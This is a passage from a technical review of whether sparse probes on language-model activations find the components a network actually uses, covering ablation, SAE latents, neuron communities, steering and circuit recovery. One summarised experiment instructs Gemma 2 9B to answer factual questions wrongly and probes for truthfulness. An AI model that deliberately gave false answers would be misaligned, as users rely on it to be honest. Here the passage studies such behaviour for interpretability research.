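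Ahmad and colleagues disagree that backups switch on after the damage. In their experiments, the contributions of 68 of 81 downstream units, such as neurons, changed almost linearly with the dose given to the main neurons. Of these 68 units, 52 opposed the main neurons' signal, and already did so in the intact model. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, which looks like repair. Under either explanation, the damage from an ablation can understate how much the ablated group normally contributes, so a small effect is weak evidence that the network does not use the group.

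A researcher can also look for backups by removing the groups found so far and repeating the search. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things and found no strong, compact backup, though it notes that one spread over many connections could still exist.

### Large coefficients and large contributions

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared equal-sized sets of SAE latents chosen in different ways. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions wrongly, and used an existing probe direction that separated true from false statements almost perfectly. They then ablated 16 of the 16,384 latents at a time and counted how often the model's answer changed between "True" and "False".

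| Latents ablated | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by a sparse mask to reproduce the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Near the top of both the alignment and gradient rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most closely aligned with the probe direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradient of the model's answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction affects the model's output. Removing the latents most aligned with it had only a third of that effect. Alignment does not measure how active a latent is, and a well-aligned latent that is rarely active contributes little to the score. The sparse mask, fitted with an ℓ1 penalty, takes activation into account, and only three of its 16 latents were among the most aligned.

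For a group-sparse probe, this suggests ranking groups by the size of their contributions $X_j\hat\beta_j$ rather than their coefficients $\hat\beta_j$. Scaling the columns to variance one partly does this already, because the coefficient on a scaled column reflects how much the original column varies.

In the same experiment, ablating 16 latents that ranked high on both alignment and gradient biased the model towards "False" and did not make it more honest. Of the 90 answers that changed, 86 went from "True" to "False", and the model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

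Tiwari and colleagues left out a logistic regression probe because its top latents depended too much on regularisation. Its training accuracy stayed at 98% or above at every regularisation strength they tried. But with the strongest regularisation, its top 30 latents had an overlap of only 0.07 with those of the unregularised probe. These lists of latents cannot all accurately describe what the model uses, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer one.

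### Neuron communities in Llama 3.1 8B

The studies so far begin with a behaviour that a researcher chose. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead searched for small groups of neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses together across many texts. Their method has four steps:

1. For each of about ten million prompts, score every MLP neuron at the last token by $|h\,\partial \log p/\partial h|$, where $h$ is its activation and $p$ is the probability of the model's top prediction. Keep the top five neurons in each layer.
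2. Link two neurons if they appear together on more prompts than their individual frequencies would predict.
3. Divide the resulting graph into densely connected communities of at most 128 neurons, at six levels of detail.
4. Test each community by ablation on about ten million new prompts.

The ablation tests use KL divergence to measure how far the next-token distribution moves from the original. A community counts as explaining a layer's contribution to a prediction if it passes two tests. Removing its neurons from that layer must give a divergence of at least 0.7, and keeping them while removing the layer's other MLP neurons must give at most 0.2. Removing nearly the whole layer must also affect the distribution, since otherwise any set of neurons would pass the second test. The same tests apply to sets of several layers. In the tests that remove other neurons, the researchers keep a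 few "always on" neurons that are important for a large share of prompts.

One community of six neurons makes the model predict a word that starts with a vowel after "an". The neurons are spread across six layers, which contain 86,016 neurons in total. On random prompts ending in "an", removing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. Keeping the six and four always-on neurons, and removing all the others in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053.

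The researchers then removed every possible subset of the six on 100 prompts, with the other neurons in those layers already ablated. Removing any single neuron left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as with all six present. Removing all six raised it to 4.56. Two of the neurons alone kept it at 0.07, but removing those two from the full group raised it only to 0.65, just under the study's threshold of 0.7 for necessity. A sparse probe that selected only these two would therefore have found a group that is sufficient within the community but not necessary. In another community, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so redundancy varies between behaviours.

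| Number of layers that one community must explain | Share of new prompts |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.3% |
| At least 4 | 8.7% |
| At least 12 | 3.3% |

Some of this coverage would occur by chance. In a smaller run, the real communities covered 9.9% of prompts. Shuffling neurons among the communities, while keeping each one's size and layers the same, reduced coverage to 2.9%.

These results support the assumption that a sparse set of neurons causes some behaviours, but only within the tested layers. The model has 32 layers, and the tests leave all attention heads and the other MLP layers intact, so a prompt can count as explained when 128 or fewer neurons account for one layer's contribution. Many of the behaviours are also narrow. Among prompts explained by communities that the researchers classified, about half involved common phrases or suppressing particular words.

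For roughly 90% of prompts, the search found no small group that explained even one layer. Shilov and colleagues stress that such groups may exist anyway. Their method looks only at the last token, may miss neurons when the gradient is a poor guide, and puts each neuron in only one community at each level of detail. Still, a researcher probing for a new property has no general reason to assume that the network computes with only a few neurons.

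The communities could also serve as groups in a group-sparse probe, since they come from the model's predictions rather than from the probe's labels.

### An ℓ1 probe compared with steering

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether a lasso probe's weights predict the effects of interventions. They trained a logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty on 32,768 SAE latents from GPT-2 Small to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The probe had about 1,400 nonzero weights and an accuracy of 76%. They then kept the 116 latents that had a nonzero weight and were active on at least 5% of the reviews.

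For each of these latents, they increased its activation at the last token and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The rank correlation was 0.41 between the signed weights and effects, but only 0.10 between their absolute values, and that second correlation could easily be chance. If weights and effects were both roughly normal around zero, a rank correlation of 0.41 would mean that the weight and effect have the same sign for about 64% of latents, compared with 50% from guessing.

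The evidence for direction is somewhat weak. In ten random samples of 20 latents each, the correlation averaged 0.32, but no individual result remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The study also covers only one small model, one SAE and one task.

The low correlation for size may be partly due to the way the researchers steered. They increased each latent in proportion to its usual activation, whereas a probe weight gives the effect of a one-unit increase. A latent with a small weight and large activations could therefore have a large effect when steered.

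The results for SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, are consistent with this. For a linear probe, SHAP gives each latent its weight times the difference between its activation and a background average. Averaged over many reviews, that difference is mostly sampling noise with a random sign, but it tends to be larger for latents whose activations vary more. The average SHAP values tracked the size of steering effects (0.26) better than the weights did, but they did not track the direction of those effects (−0.05).

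In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found a closer connection between prediction and steering. They matched single SAE latents in Gemma 2 9B to topic tags on Stack Exchange posts by how well each latent's activity predicted the tag. They then fixed each matched latent at a high value and had another model judge the generated text. The steering worked almost as well as a reference method that fine-tunes the model. They also filtered for latents with a strong effect on the output, but leaving out this filter made only a modest difference.

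This shows that latents chosen for prediction can make a model write about a topic. It does not show that the model normally relies on them to do so, because the researchers set the latents to unusually high values and chose the best value for each one. They also scored each latent separately, whereas a latent's weight in a lasso probe depends on which other latents the probe uses.

### Lasso regression on networks with known circuits

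CircuitLasso, introduced in the section on labels and noise, is a more favourable case for sparse regression. Yin and colleagues tested it on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. A circuit here is a list of edges, each meaning that one component affects another. They compared CircuitLasso with edge attribution patching (EAP) and a refined version, EAP-ig. EAP uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if an edge carried activations from a different prompt.

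| Method | Wrong or missing edges per network | Precision | Recall | Seconds per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 16.3 |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 49.1 |
| EAP | 3.61 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 33.7 |

The error and time are averages over 17 networks, while precision and recall cover the 16 synthetic ones. CircuitLasso comes close to EAP-ig in a third of the time, without any interventions. However, the synthetic circuits have only two to eight edges, averaging 3.3. A method that returned no edges would therefore make an average of 3.3 errors per synthetic network, compared with 2.3 for CircuitLasso.

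Most of CircuitLasso's errors are omissions. It misses more than half of the correct edges, but the edges it selects are usually correct. It added seven wrong edges in total, all in two of the 16 networks. In three other networks it returned no edges, which count as zero precision in the table.

Several features of this test make it easier than probing for a label. The regression's target is the activation of a later component, which the network computes from earlier ones. The order of the layers determines which components can affect which others. The data also include prompts altered to change the behaviour under study, so the relevant activations vary more than they might in ordinary text.

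Yin and colleagues call CircuitLasso a surrogate for finding which components depend on which. They do not claim that it recovers causal effects, and they note that the regression leaves out some causes. They use the size of a coefficient to rank edges, not to measure an effect. When they applied the method to SAE latents in GPT-2 Small, it linked a latent for words ending in "-self" to one for hunger and thirst. They call this correlation spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences.

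They also argue that the lasso still finds the right edges when the linear model is moderately wrong. Their argument is not enough to show this, because correlated activations can make the lasso select wrong edges even when the linear model is exactly right.

The InterpBench result is stronger evidence than the steering study in one respect, because the correct circuits are known. But the steering study is closer to how researchers use group-sparse probes, since its target is a human label and its language model was not built around a known circuit. Neither result justifies treating coefficient sizes as effect sizes. Researchers interested in causes should, where possible, use the network's own output or a later activation as the target instead of a label.

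### Testing a selection by ablation

To find out whether a network uses the groups that a probe selected, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Before fitting the probe, choose an output to measure, such as the difference in logits between a French and an English continuation.
2. Fit the probe and fix the list of selected groups.
3. On new texts, replace all selected groups at once with their activations from texts of the opposite class, and record the change in the output.
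4. Do the same for many random sets of unselected groups, with the same number of groups from the same layers.
5. Do the same for the unselected groups that correlate most strongly with the selected ones.
6. Keep the selected groups and ablate the others in the same layers, to test sufficiency.

Removing all selected groups together avoids some of the problems with redundancy. If this does more damage than removing any of 199 random sets, the p-value is 0.005. Three heads out of 32 can be chosen in only 4,960 ways, so a researcher could even test every possible set.

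The random sets should also disturb the activations by a similar amount. Tiwari and colleagues checked this. The latents most aligned with the probe made up 13.9% of the length of the activation vector, compared with 5.7% for the latents that ranked high on both measures. The second set still changed more answers, so the size of the disturbance cannot explain its stronger effect.

Correlated groups are the more demanding comparison, because a random group rarely carries the same signal as a selected one.

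| Damage from the selected groups | Damage from correlated, unselected groups | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Well above random | Near random | The network uses the selected groups for this behaviour |
| Well above random | Well above random | The network uses both sets, so the probe found only part of the causal set |
| Near random | Well above random | The probe selected stand-ins for the groups in use |
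| Near random | Near random | The network uses neither set, or each can replace the other |

In the last case, the researcher should ablate both sets together. If the damage is then well above that from random sets of the combined size, each set can compensate for the loss of the other. In the example at the start of this section, ablating $h_2$ changes nothing and ablating $h_1$ destroys the output, so the researcher would learn from the comparison with correlated groups that the probe had selected $h_2$ as a stand-in for $h_1$.
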